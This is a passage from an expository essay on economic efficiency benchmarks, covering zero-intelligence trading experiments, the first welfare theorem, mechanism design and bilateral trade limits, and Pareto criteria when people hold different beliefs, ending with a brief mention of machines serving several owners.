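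The auction makes that kind of matching unlikely. A buyer who picks a random bid between 0 and 10 bids above 9 only one time in ten, so rarely trades with the seller whose cost is 9. A buyer with a value of 2 becomes the highest bidder only when the other buyers all bid very low. Since the highest bid and the lowest offer take priority, the traders with the most to gain tend to trade with each other first. Those who don't trade can try again in the next round of bidding.

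Gode and Sunder also found that the mechanism's expected efficiency never fell below about 80 per cent in a mathematical model with one high-value buyer, one low-cost seller and unlimited numbers of less suitable traders. Sunder contrasts this with allocation by fiat, under which efficiency can be arbitrarily low or even negative.

### The dispute over the result

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, objected that the random traders' success depended on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. When the curves were asymmetric, average prices could be far from the competitive equilibrium, and Cliff and Bruten could use probability theory to predict how far. They proposed "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, which use a simple form of machine learning and behave much more like people.

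Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers, so competition should push the price down to 50. Constrained random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price must be too high. The market could still be fully efficient if every buyer who values the good at more than 50 gets one, because efficiency depends on who trades and the price only determines how each buyer and seller divide their gain. Cliff and Bruten's argument therefore weakens Gode and Sunder's claim about prices more than their claim about efficiency. However, *Time Matters* (2021), a paper on automated traders, credits Cliff with showing that efficiency also falls short of human levels.

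Gjerstad and Shachat dispute both claims in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In their simulations of 150 trading periods with constrained random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for traders that learned from past bids and trades. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that prices in the random markets do not converge in any useful sense.

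On efficiency, Gjerstad and Shachat object to how Gode and Sunder classified the ban on losses. Gode and Sunder had called it a budget constraint, and so a form of "market discipline" rather than a property of the traders. But a buyer who values a load of wheat at $600 may well have $1,000 to spend. The market's organisers can stop the buyer from bidding more than $1,000, but they don't know that the buyer values the wheat at only $600. Refusing to pay $700 is the buyer's own decision, which Gjerstad and Shachat call individual rationality.

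This objection is persuasive, and Tubaro likewise concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence. The improvement from about 90 to 99 per cent should be credited to the traders' behaviour rather than the auction, which was the same for both kinds of program. The more surprising finding still holds, that human judgement added almost nothing to the ability to refuse a loss in these markets. But it has limits, as Ladley reports that efficiency drops when the random traders take part in several linked markets.

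### Separating the agents from the rules

An efficiency score depends on both the agents and the rules under which they act. To measure what the agents contribute, an experimenter has to hold the rules fixed and change the agents, as Gode and Sunder did. The opposite comparison shows what the rules contribute. Gjerstad and Shachat recount that in Edward Chamberlin's 1948 laboratory market, people who met at random and negotiated captured only a fraction of the possible gains. When people traded through a double auction instead, in experiments Vernon Smith published in 1962, they captured nearly all of them.

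Random traders are useful for testing market rules because their behaviour stays the same when the rules change, whereas people adapt. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so the traders had to draw new prices. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2009) kept the random traders and changed this resampling rule to look for a better auction.

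The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma depends just as much on its rules. Suppose an outside authority fines each defector 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the players who ended up at (1,1) now reach (3,3), with the same preferences and way of reasoning.

A baseline makes the agents' contribution measurable. If simple agents achieve an efficiency of E₀ under certain rules and the agents under test achieve E, the tested agents have captured a share of the remaining gains equal to

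(E − E₀)/(1 − E₀).

If we take 90 per cent as the figure for the unconstrained programs, the students' 99 per cent is nine-tenths of the way from that baseline to 100 per cent: (0.99 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.9. With the constrained programs as the baseline, the same calculation gives roughly zero. The choice of baseline matters just as much for the scores of negotiating AI agents.

Efficiency can also hide differences between individual traders, since it adds up everyone's gains. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder recommended a different measure of traders' intelligence, called profit dispersion. If a_i is trader i's actual profit, π_i is its profit at the competitive equilibrium and n is the number of traders, the measure is

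√(Σ (a_i − π_i)²/n), summing over all traders i.

If one trader makes 10 more than its equilibrium profit and another makes 10 less, total gains and therefore efficiency are unchanged, but profit dispersion rises. Ladley notes that in the 1993 experiment, dispersion tended to fall slightly from one trading day to the next among the students but not among the random programs, which could not learn from the day before.

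## What do the criteria assume that agents know?

Each trader in Gode and Sunder's markets knew its own values or costs and nobody else's, yet the markets came close to the Pareto frontier. The first welfare theorem is the general result about markets and the frontier, and its proof shows what traders must know for a market to be Pareto optimal. They need to know less than "perfect information" suggests, but real traders often lack some of that knowledge.

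### The first welfare theorem

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation in which everyone holds the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand for every good. By the first welfare theorem, every such allocation is Pareto optimal.

The proof adds up budgets. Let p be the list of prices, e_i the goods that person i starts with and x_i the goods that i ends up with. Person i can spend p·e_i, the market value of e_i. Now suppose that the theorem is false, so that some feasible allocation y is a Pareto improvement on x. At least one person, j, strictly prefers y_j to x_j. If j could have afforded y_j, j would have bought it, so

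p·y_j > p·e_j.

Everyone else likes y_i at least as much as x_i. Such a bundle cannot cost less than i's budget, because i could then have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and ended up better off than with x_i. So p·y_i ≥ p·e_i for all of them. Adding up over everybody gives

Σ p·y_i > Σ p·e_i.

But y only redistributes the goods that people started with, so the two totals must be equal. This contradiction means that no such y exists. The same argument works with firms if they maximise profit at the same prices.

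Nobody in this argument needs to know what anyone else wants or owns. But the claim that j "would have bought" y_j is true only if j knows the price of y_j and what the goods in it are like. Everything in y must also be for sale, including goods delivered only in some circumstances, such as an umbrella if it rains, so the theorem assumes a market for every contingency.

The two agents who shared items X and Y show what happens when one of these markets is missing. A holds Y, B holds X, and the two items have the same price, so each agent can afford one item. A buys X, B buys Y, and they reach (8,9). But if A doubts that X works, as it did earlier, it keeps Y, and the two stay at (4,3) even if X does work. The missing market is one for X with a guarantee. If B promises to reverse the swap if X turns out to be broken, A ends up with 8 if X works and 4 if it doesn't, while keeping Y would give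 it 4 either way. B ends up with 9 instead of 3 if X works, and with nothing if it doesn't, as before. Neither can lose from the deal, whatever they believe about X. The deal requires that both can check whether X works and that B cannot escape the promise.

Real economies lack many such markets. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when such markets are missing, a government with no better information than the traders can generally find a Pareto improvement. The theorem also assumes that no trader can influence prices, which is plausible in a large market but not when one buyer faces one seller.

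### Hayek and the price of tin

The welfare theorem did not settle the argument between socialists and defenders of the market. Myerson (2007) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, that a proof that free markets allocate goods efficiently leaves open whether a command economy could do equally well. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument to information. He granted that working out the best use of resources would be a problem "purely of logic", or nearly so, for anyone who had all the relevant facts about people's preferences and the available means. He objected that no single mind ever has those facts.

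Hayek was thinking of what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place" more than of scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. People cannot pass such knowledge to a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

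Hayek argued that markets can work even though traders know less than a planner would. He considered the most significant fact about the price system to be "how little the individual participants need to know". In his example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of it dries up. The price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know which event took place, or where. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause.

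The argument implies that it is unfair to judge economic agents against an all-knowing planner, since nobody could be one. Hayek complained that economists' habit of assuming near-perfect knowledge had led them to judge the price system by misleading standards. The argument also implies that ignorance of other people's circumstances is a poor excuse in a busy market, where a trader can learn most of what it needs from the price.

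But no single tin user can change the price. By contrast, someone who owns the only mine for miles around, and suspects that the local smelter is desperate, has good reason to ask for more than the tin is worth to them, and the smelter has good reason to hide its desperation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) reports results that fit this distinction. As the number of traders in a double auction grows, prices come to reflect all their private information, as Hayek argued. But when a group must agree unanimously to pay for a public good, such as a drainage system, the probability that the project is funded tends to zero as the group grows.

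### Getting people to reveal what they know

Leonid Hurwicz turned Hayek's theme into mathematics. He defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Markets, auctions and planning boards all fit this definition, so economists could compare them. In 1972 he also asked whether it would be in people's interest to send truthful messages. A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is in their interest, and the conditions it must satisfy are called incentive constraints.

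Myerson illustrates them with a seller and a buyer who negotiate the sale of an object through a mediator. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each trader knows only its own value and considers the other's two values equally likely. Myerson calls a trader "weak" if it would accept many prices (the seller at $0 and the buyer at $100) and "strong" otherwise. The two can gain from a trade unless both are strong.

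The mediator might ask the buyer and seller for their values, recommend a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and set the price halfway between them. A weak seller that answers honestly then sells for $10 to a strong buyer or $50 to a weak one, and expects a profit of $30. It will instead lie and claim to be strong, because it then loses the strong buyer but sells to the weak one for $90, and expects a profit of $45.

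More complicated rules cannot avoid this problem, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any rules and any equilibrium they lead to, a mediator could ask everyone for their private information and then make the moves they would have made themselves. The outcome would be the same, and nobody would gain by lying to the mediator, since a profitable lie would correspond to a profitable change of strategy under the original rules. Anyone looking for the best rules can therefore consider only mechanisms in which nobody gains by lying.

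In this case, the mediator can make honesty pay by sometimes blocking a good trade. Let two weak traders always trade at $50. Let a weak and a strong trader trade with probability q, at a price that leaves the weak one a profit of y. A weak trader expects 0.5qy + 25 from honesty and 0.5q(100 − y) from pretending to be strong, so honesty requires

q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The strong trader will refuse to take part if y is more than 20. Here are three of the plans that satisfy both conditions, with each trader's expected profit.

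| Probability q | Margin y | Strong trader | Weak trader | Before learning its type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $20 | $0 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 5/8 | $10 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $15.63 |
| 1/2 | $0 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $15.00 |

If the mediator could see both values, each trader could expect $17.50. With q = 5/6, the mediator still blocks a beneficial trade in one in 12 cases, but according to Myerson, no incentive-compatible plan does this less often.

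### Six concepts of efficiency

Which of these plans is efficient depends on what the traders know when the plans are evaluated. A trader who does not yet know its type would choose q = 5/6, and one who knows that it is strong would choose q = 1/2. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six concepts of efficiency by combining three stages of information with whether incentive constraints are recognised. All six apply to a decision rule, which specifies an outcome for every combination of types, rather than to a single allocation.

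| Stage | Who must not lose from a change | Plans that pass if rivals must be incentive compatible | Plans that pass if they need not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Each person, before learning their type | q = 5/6 | None |
| Interim | Each type of each person | All three | None |
| Ex post | Each person, for each combination of types | All three | None |

The last column is empty because all three plans sometimes block a good trade. A rule that ignored incentives could allow the trade and share out the gain.

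The ex ante test is the hardest to pass. A change that never hurts anyone, for any combination of types, and sometimes helps someone is also an improvement at the interim and ex ante stages, but an improvement at an earlier stage may not be one at a later stage. Moving from q = 1/2 to q = 5/6 raises everyone's expected profit ex ante but costs a strong trader $5 at the interim stage.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines a mechanism as incentive efficient if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs, subject to the incentive constraints. At the interim stage, each type can have its own weight. Of the three plans in Myerson's example, q = 1/2 gives the highest sum if the weight on strong types is more than 5/3 of the weight on weak types, and q = 5/6 does if it is less. Ex ante, the two types must have equal weight because they are equally likely, so only q =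 5/6 maximises the sum.

Holmstrom and Myerson also found that everyone involved may reject an incentive-efficient rule. A mild version of this can happen with q = 5/6. Suppose both traders are strong. Each expects nothing from this plan and $5 from the plan with q = 1/2, so both would support a proposal to switch. But once both have said so, each can infer that the other is strong and that no trade can benefit them, so neither can still expect the $5. When people choose between rules after learning their types, their choices reveal information, which changes what the rules are worth.

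Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can resist unanimous rejection of this kind, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) found that the same leakage of information may restrict what people can achieve if they negotiate a mechanism after learning their types, but that they lose nothing by it under at least one procedure for choosing the mechanism.

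### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, measured how much two traders lose because each keeps its value private. In their main example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each trader knows only its own number.

The first-best rule is to trade whenever v exceeds c. For a given v, the average gain, counting no trade as zero, is v²/2. Averaging this over all values of v gives first-best expected gains of 1/6.

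No mechanism can achieve this if it must be incentive compatible, neither trader may expect a loss from taking part, and no outsider pays a subsidy. Suppose that trade took place whenever v exceeded c. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + ε, could pretend to have the value v, get the same deal and gain an extra ε each time it traded, or vε on average. To deter this pretence, the mechanism must leave the second buyer better off than the first by at least that amount. Adding up these steps from 0 to v, a buyer with value v must expect a profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two traders must therefore expect at least 1/3 between them on average, but their trades create only 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6 is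 the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

Trading less often reduces what the mechanism must pay for honesty. Suppose that trade takes place only if v exceeds c by at least t. The two profits needed to keep the traders honest now add up to

(1 − t)³/3,

and the expected gains from trade are

(1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6.

At t = 0 the profits are 1/3 and the gains 1/6, as before. Both equal 9/64 at t = 1/4, and for any smaller t the gains do not cover the profits. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other kind of rule does better, so the traders can expect to gain at most 9/64 between them, or about 84 per cent of the first-best. They forgo 44 per cent of the beneficial trades but only 16 per cent of the gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

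Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that can reach this limit. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, at least over the range where trade is possible. If the seller's cost is 0.4 and the buyer's value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer bids about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Each played its best strategy, and no other rules would have let such traders do better on average, though an observer who could see both values would say that they had bungled the deal. Traders may still fall short of the limit, because the game has infinitely many other equilibria, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and in the worst of them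 nobody gains anything.

The theorem requires that the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps. If the object were worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every beneficial trade. The theorem also requires that traders be free to refuse to take part after learning their values. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism in 1979 that is fully efficient without a subsidy, but some people who already know their values would rather stay out of it. Two firms could use such a mechanism if they signed a contract before learning their costs and values, but it would not work for two strangers haggling over a used car, who already know what the car is worth to them.

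Initial ownership can matter too. In Myerson's example with the mediator, suppose the trader who values the object at $20 or $100 owned it at the start, instead of the one who values it at $0 or $80. At a fixed price of $50, the object would then always end up with the trader who values it more.

Under other distributions, the loss can be much larger than 16 per cent. The "second-best" is the largest expected gain that satisfies all of Myerson and Satterthwaite's constraints. The preprint *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second-best is at least half the first-best for any independent distributions of v and c. No higher guarantee is possible, because some distributions bring the ratio arbitrarily close to one half. Earlier results had placed the best possible guarantee somewhere between 32 and 74 per cent. *Second-Best Gains from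 Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) applies the same benchmark to markets in which many buyers and sellers have to be paired.

### When information makes everyone worse off

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, found that A and B would not always do better if they were told everything, even under the textbook assumption of perfect and costless markets.

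Suppose that A will own 10 units of food if it rains and none if it is sunny, while B will own 10 units if it is sunny and none if it rains. Rain and sun are equally likely, and each person's utility is the square root of the number of units they eat. If they don't share, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58. If they insure each other by agreeing to split the food equally, each gets 5 units in either case and a utility of √5, or about 2.24.

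Now suppose that a perfect weather forecast comes out before they have signed anything. If it predicts rain, A will receive 10 units and has no reason to share, and B has nothing to offer in return. If it predicts sun, their positions are reversed. Either way, they won't insure each other, so before the forecast each has an expected utility of only √2.5, or about 1.58. The forecast is therefore as bad for each of them as losing half of their 5 insured units.

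A single agent who maximises expected utility never loses on average from free information, because it can always ignore the information. A and B each lose from the forecast because the other hears it too. Either could profit from hearing it alone. If only A heard it and B suspected nothing, A would refuse the insurance when rain was forecast and accept it when sunshine was forecast. A's expected utility would rise to about 2.70 and B's would fall to about 1.12. Each may therefore be willing to pay for the forecast, even though both would prefer that nobody had it.

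Hirshleifer asked how much a whole community of similar individuals should pay an outsider to tell all of them which state was coming. In a passage that the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) reproduces, he answered "NONE". Such people have no opposite risks to insure, so the news is worthless to them, while for A and B it is harmful. This assumes that nobody can do anything useful with the news. If the forecast came early enough for A and B to plant a different crop, it might be worth more to them than the insurance. It would also do no harm if it came out after they had signed the insurance contract.

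The forecast makes both A and B worse off only by the ex ante standard, which compares their prospects before either knows the weather. The harm can't be seen from the final allocation alone, because once it has rained, 10 units for A and none for B is Pareto optimal, and so is 5 units each.

### A fair benchmark for agents with private information

First-best gains are what someone who saw both v and c could achieve. A score against them therefore combines the agents' mistakes with the unavoidable loss from private information. Suppose a pair of agents trades many times in the uniform example and gains 0.13 on average. They have captured 78 per cent of the first-best gains, but 92 per cent of the most that any voluntary and self-financing rules allow. The 92 per cent is the fairer measure of how well they did, because no pair of agents with opposed interests could have gained more than such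 rules allow.

That benchmark still assumes the best possible rules, but the agents may have had no say in the rules they follow. If the rules let the seller make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a profit-maximising seller asks for (1 + c)/2.

| Rule | Trade takes place when | Expected gains | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | v exceeds c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best incentive-compatible, self-financing rule | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
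| Seller names a price | v is at least (1 + c)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |

If a seller and a buyer both play perfectly under the take-it-or-leave-it rule, together they score 75 per cent of the first-best. The missing quarter is due to the rules and private information, not to the seller's error. A grade for the seller alone should compare its profit with the most it could have expected, given its cost, the rules and the buyers it was likely to meet.

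These figures are averages, so they can't be used to judge a single deal. If a seller with a cost of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 fail to trade, they may still have played perfectly under two of the three attainable rules in the table. We can tell whether the agents fall short only by looking at many such negotiations.

The 9/64 benchmark also depends on assumptions about how the agents think. Both must know the distributions of v and c, and when their beliefs conflict, it is no longer clear what counts as a Pareto improvement. Liu and colleagues note that second-best mechanisms tend to be complex and to rely heavily on the exact distributions. The benchmark also assumes that the traders reach an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) instead considers traders who reason only a few steps ahead about each other, and finds that the revelation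 principle then fails. If a designer cannot tell how many steps the traders think, the only mechanisms that lead them to report truthfully post a price at random and let each side accept or refuse it. In the uniform example, no posted price yields more than 1/8, so 1/8 is a more realistic target than 9/64 for agents of unknown sophistication.

The first-best is the right standard when the agents have no reason to deceive each other. Two purchasing programs that belong to the same company and serve only its profit can share their true values and trade whenever v exceeds c. If they can communicate freely and still capture only 84 per cent of the possible gains, private information does not justify the shortfall.

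## What happens when the parties hold different beliefs?

In the bargaining examples, the buyer and the seller kept their values private but agreed on how likely each possible value was. People often disagree about the odds as well, even after hearing each other's views. Two parties may then both want a change only because each expects a result that the other thinks unlikely. The change is an ex ante Pareto improvement by their own beliefs, but an outsider may doubt that it improves anything.

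### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country, L, with old traditions of handicraft and farming, and a fast-growing, Westernised neighbour, T. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of L agree. One group in L wants the bridge because it expects an influx of products, people and techniques from T to end the old way of life, which it would welcome. The other group treasures the old way of life, but wants the bridge because it thinks that L is too small to interest T's businessmen and that the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity because the two groups want the bridge for different reasons, and he argues that their agreement gives the organisation no case for building it.

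In a numerical example with the same structure, act a leads to outcome c if event E happens and to outcome c′ if it does not. Act b does the reverse. Each person has a utility of 1 for the outcome they want and 0 for the other.

| | Probability of E | Wants | Expected utility of a | Expected utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | c | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | c′ | 0.9 | 0.1 |

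Both strictly prefer a. But no shared probability p for E would make them both do so, because person 1 would strictly prefer a only if p were above one half, and person 2 only if it were below. Whichever act they choose, one will end with 1 and the other with 0.

Mongin's argument concerns an observer who has to rank a and b on behalf of society. It has three premises:

- The observer needs a reason to rank a above b.
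- The mere fact that people prefer a is not such a reason.
- The observer may use only people's preferences and their own reasons for them.

It follows that the observer's reasons must come from the individuals' reasons. Here those reasons conflict, because person 1 thinks that E is likely and that c is better, and person 2 denies both. To choose between them, the observer would need a further principle, which the last premise excludes. The observer therefore has no obligation to prefer a and none to prefer b. The argument does not assume that anyone is irrational, since both people maximise expected utility and can explain their choices.

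The second premise is the most open to dispute. Mongin defends it by pointing out that preferring reading to gymnastics does not show that someone should skip exercise, and that a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for him. Anyone who thinks satisfying people's preferences is valuable in itself will reject the premise.

Mongin also applies the argument to a case where everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge will certainly end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want only the first effect and "sentimentalists" only the second, but each group accepts the unwanted effect to get the one it wants. He thinks the observer need not endorse this agreement either. The argument is less convincing here, because both groups know all the facts and each will get a result it prefers.

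### The impossibility of a fair compromise

Mongin proved in 1995 that little of Harsanyi's theorem holds when people's beliefs differ. Suppose that the individuals and the observer all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and that the individuals' beliefs and tastes are varied enough. If the observer respects every unanimous strict preference, the observer must adopt one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities, which is a form of dictatorship. If the observer must also respect unanimous indifference and side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, the requirements contradict each other.

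Suppose person 1 gives E a probability of 0.9, person 2 gives it 0.1, and the observer gives it 0.5 and gives some weight to each person's utility. Person 1 is offered a bet that adds 1 unit to their utility if E happens and subtracts 5 if it doesn't. The bet doesn't affect person 2. Person 1 expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, but the observer expects person 1 to lose 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. The observer therefore opposes a bet that one person wants and the other is indifferent to. With suitable stakes, the same conflict arises for any probability except 0.9, so the observer must use 0.9. Bets that affect only person 2 likewise require the observer to use 0.1, and the observer can't use both. The observer can avoid this contradiction only by giving one person's utility no weight, and then fails to side with that person when the other is indifferent.

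According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle and keeping the requirement that the observer maximise expected utility. He objects that this requirement needs its own defence, since a standard for individuals may not suit someone who judges on their behalf. One reason for doubt is that it seems fair to toss a coin to decide who gets a single kidney. The argument from spurious unanimity avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the observer maximising anything.

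### Agreement about probabilities

A milder response is to keep the Pareto principle only where people's beliefs agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Under their condition, society can average people's probabilities and, separately, their utilities. With equal weights, society would give E a probability of 0.5 and value c and c′ equally, so it would be indifferent between a and b.

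But people can agree on a probability and still mislead an observer. Mongin shows this with an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball asks each separately for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball answers 0.1, because the other person would also have to have drawn white. Someone who drew a black ball answers 0.9. If both answer 0.1, both must have drawn white, so the observer can be certain that the number is even and should reject the probability on which they agree.

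If the two heard each other's answers, they would work this out too and change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the 2004 condition, which can bind society to a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. One way round this is to use the weaker Pareto axioms that Pivato and Tchouante describe, which still lead to a weighted sum of utilities but place no limits on what society believes. Other methods can then settle the probabilities.

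Another suggestion is that people should talk until they agree. In Billot and Qu's *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (2022), people can repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's. Suppose person 1 gives both opinions equal weight, while person 2 gives three-quarters of the weight to their own. Their probabilities for E move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.3 after one round, and eventually settle at about 0.37. Person 1 then prefers b and person 2 still prefers a, so the spurious agreement disappears. However, averaging opinions doesn't share the evidence behind them. The two people at the urn would both start at 0.1 and stay there, however long they averaged.

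### Three repairs to the Pareto criterion

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice thinks an apple is worth two bananas and Bob thinks a banana is worth two apples, so she trades her banana for his apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third, so they bet their dollars on it.

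Ann and Bill's trade is mathematically identical to Alice and Bob's if "a dollar if oil is above $100" and "a dollar if it isn't" count as two goods, so the first welfare theorem covers both. But unlike Alice and Bob, who can both be right about what they like, Ann and Bill can't both be right about the oil price.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition. Option f "no-betting-Pareto dominates" option g if everyone affected by the change strictly prefers f by their own beliefs, and they would all still strictly prefer f under some single probability assignment, even if none of them holds it. Act a fails this test against b, but many trades between people who disagree pass it. In one of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of success and Barry gives it 0.3. Barry puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. He gains on average if the chance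 of success is above one in six, and Agnes, who risks none of her own money, gains at any positive chance. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would also want it if they shared any estimate above one in six.

This test has the practical advantage that an assessor can apply it without knowing what anyone believes. But allowing any belief also creates a loophole, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we add a third possibility, which persons 1 and 2 both consider impossible, where a would give each of them 1 and b would give them nothing. A belief that gives this possibility a probability of one half, and divides the rest equally between the other two, would make both prefer a. So a now passes the test, although neither person's beliefs have changed.

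Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, count a unanimous preference only if it holds under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition, which they call belief-proof Pareto, is equivalent to averaging beliefs and tastes separately. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, express the idea as an exchange of beliefs, in which each person must still prefer the option when using anyone else's probabilities. With person 2's probability for E, person 1 would expect 0.1 from a and 0.9 from b, so a fails this test. The third possibility makes no difference because neither person gives it any weight.

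A trade can fail these two conditions, but that does not show that it is harmful. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a criterion that can identify harmful trades. They describe a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe was 90 per cent sure that it did, and Bob was 90 per cent sure that it did not. The loser would pay the winner $100, and since they had to cut the pillow open to find out, the winner would replace it for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But the $100 would only pass from one to the other, so together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

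Brunnermeier and colleagues call one option belief-neutral inferior to another if its total expected utility is lower under every reasonable belief, meaning every weighted average of the parties' own beliefs. Calculating the total requires weights on the parties' utilities, but they also offer a version without these weights, in which an allocation is inefficient if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would be a Pareto improvement. For example, if Joe is right about the odds, Bob could give him $80, the average payment Joe expects from the bet, and they could keep the pillow.

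The table compares the criteria, with equal weights for the last one. In the middle column, act a lowers each person's utility by 0.1, so each expects 0.8 from it instead of 0.9.

| Criterion | a instead of b | a instead of b, at a cost of 0.1 each | Barry funds Agnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Pareto | Better | Better | Better |
| No-betting Pareto | No verdict | No verdict | Better |
| Belief-proof Pareto | No verdict | No verdict | Better |
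| Belief-neutral total | Equal | Worse | Better |

The belief-neutral criterion is also incomplete. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the story so that Bob suspects the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. The bet then creates a gain if Bob's beliefs are right and a loss if Joe's are, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the bet is socially beneficial.

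All these tests assume that people have exact probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura instead give each person a range of probabilities. A person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every probability in the range. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both think E's probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither will judge b at least as good as a, person 1 because E might be likely and person 2 because it might be unlikely. An observer who weights the two people equally must still judge b at least as good as a, since both acts always produce a total utility of 1. This conflicts with what seems a natural principle, that society should not judge b at least as good as a if neither person does.

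The two people have the same beliefs, but their unanimity is still spurious because they rely on different parts of the same range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if tastes are diverse enough, an observer who follows this principle can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people share one exact probability assignment. They avoid the problem by limiting the principle to choices on which people's tastes do not conflict.

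### The defence of voluntary trade

The plain Pareto principle is attractive because it supports letting two adults bet when they understand the bet, know that they disagree and harm nobody else. It is hard to see what gives anyone the right to stop them, and an official who did so would seem to be claiming better judgement than theirs. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention the view that rational people can start from different beliefs, just as they can differ in their attitudes to risk. This view strengthens the case for allowing the bet, because the bet then need not reveal any mistake in reasoning.

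They reply that each bettor expects to win at the other's expense. Joe expects to gain $35 from the bet and expects Bob to lose $85. They treat this as a kind of externality, a harm that one person's choice does to another, although one of the three objects to using the word so broadly. Qu, who proposes a similar criterion, accepts that restricting such trades is a form of "benevolent paternalism". He cites the example of a duel, which both parties may enter willingly because each expects to win.

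The defence is a strong argument for letting people bet, but it does not show that the bet improves anything. Mongin makes a related distinction between the Pareto principle and democratic sovereignty. If the people of L vote for the bridge, their government may have to respect the vote whatever their reasons were, but an outside body still could not conclude from the vote that the bridge would do good. The defence is weaker when the traders are using other people's money. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for regulation most compelling in that situation, and a trade between two retirement funds would trouble them if it failed their test.

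### A machine with two owners

The problem also arises when people with different beliefs share a machine that acts for them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what policy such a machine should follow to be Pareto optimal by its owners' own beliefs.

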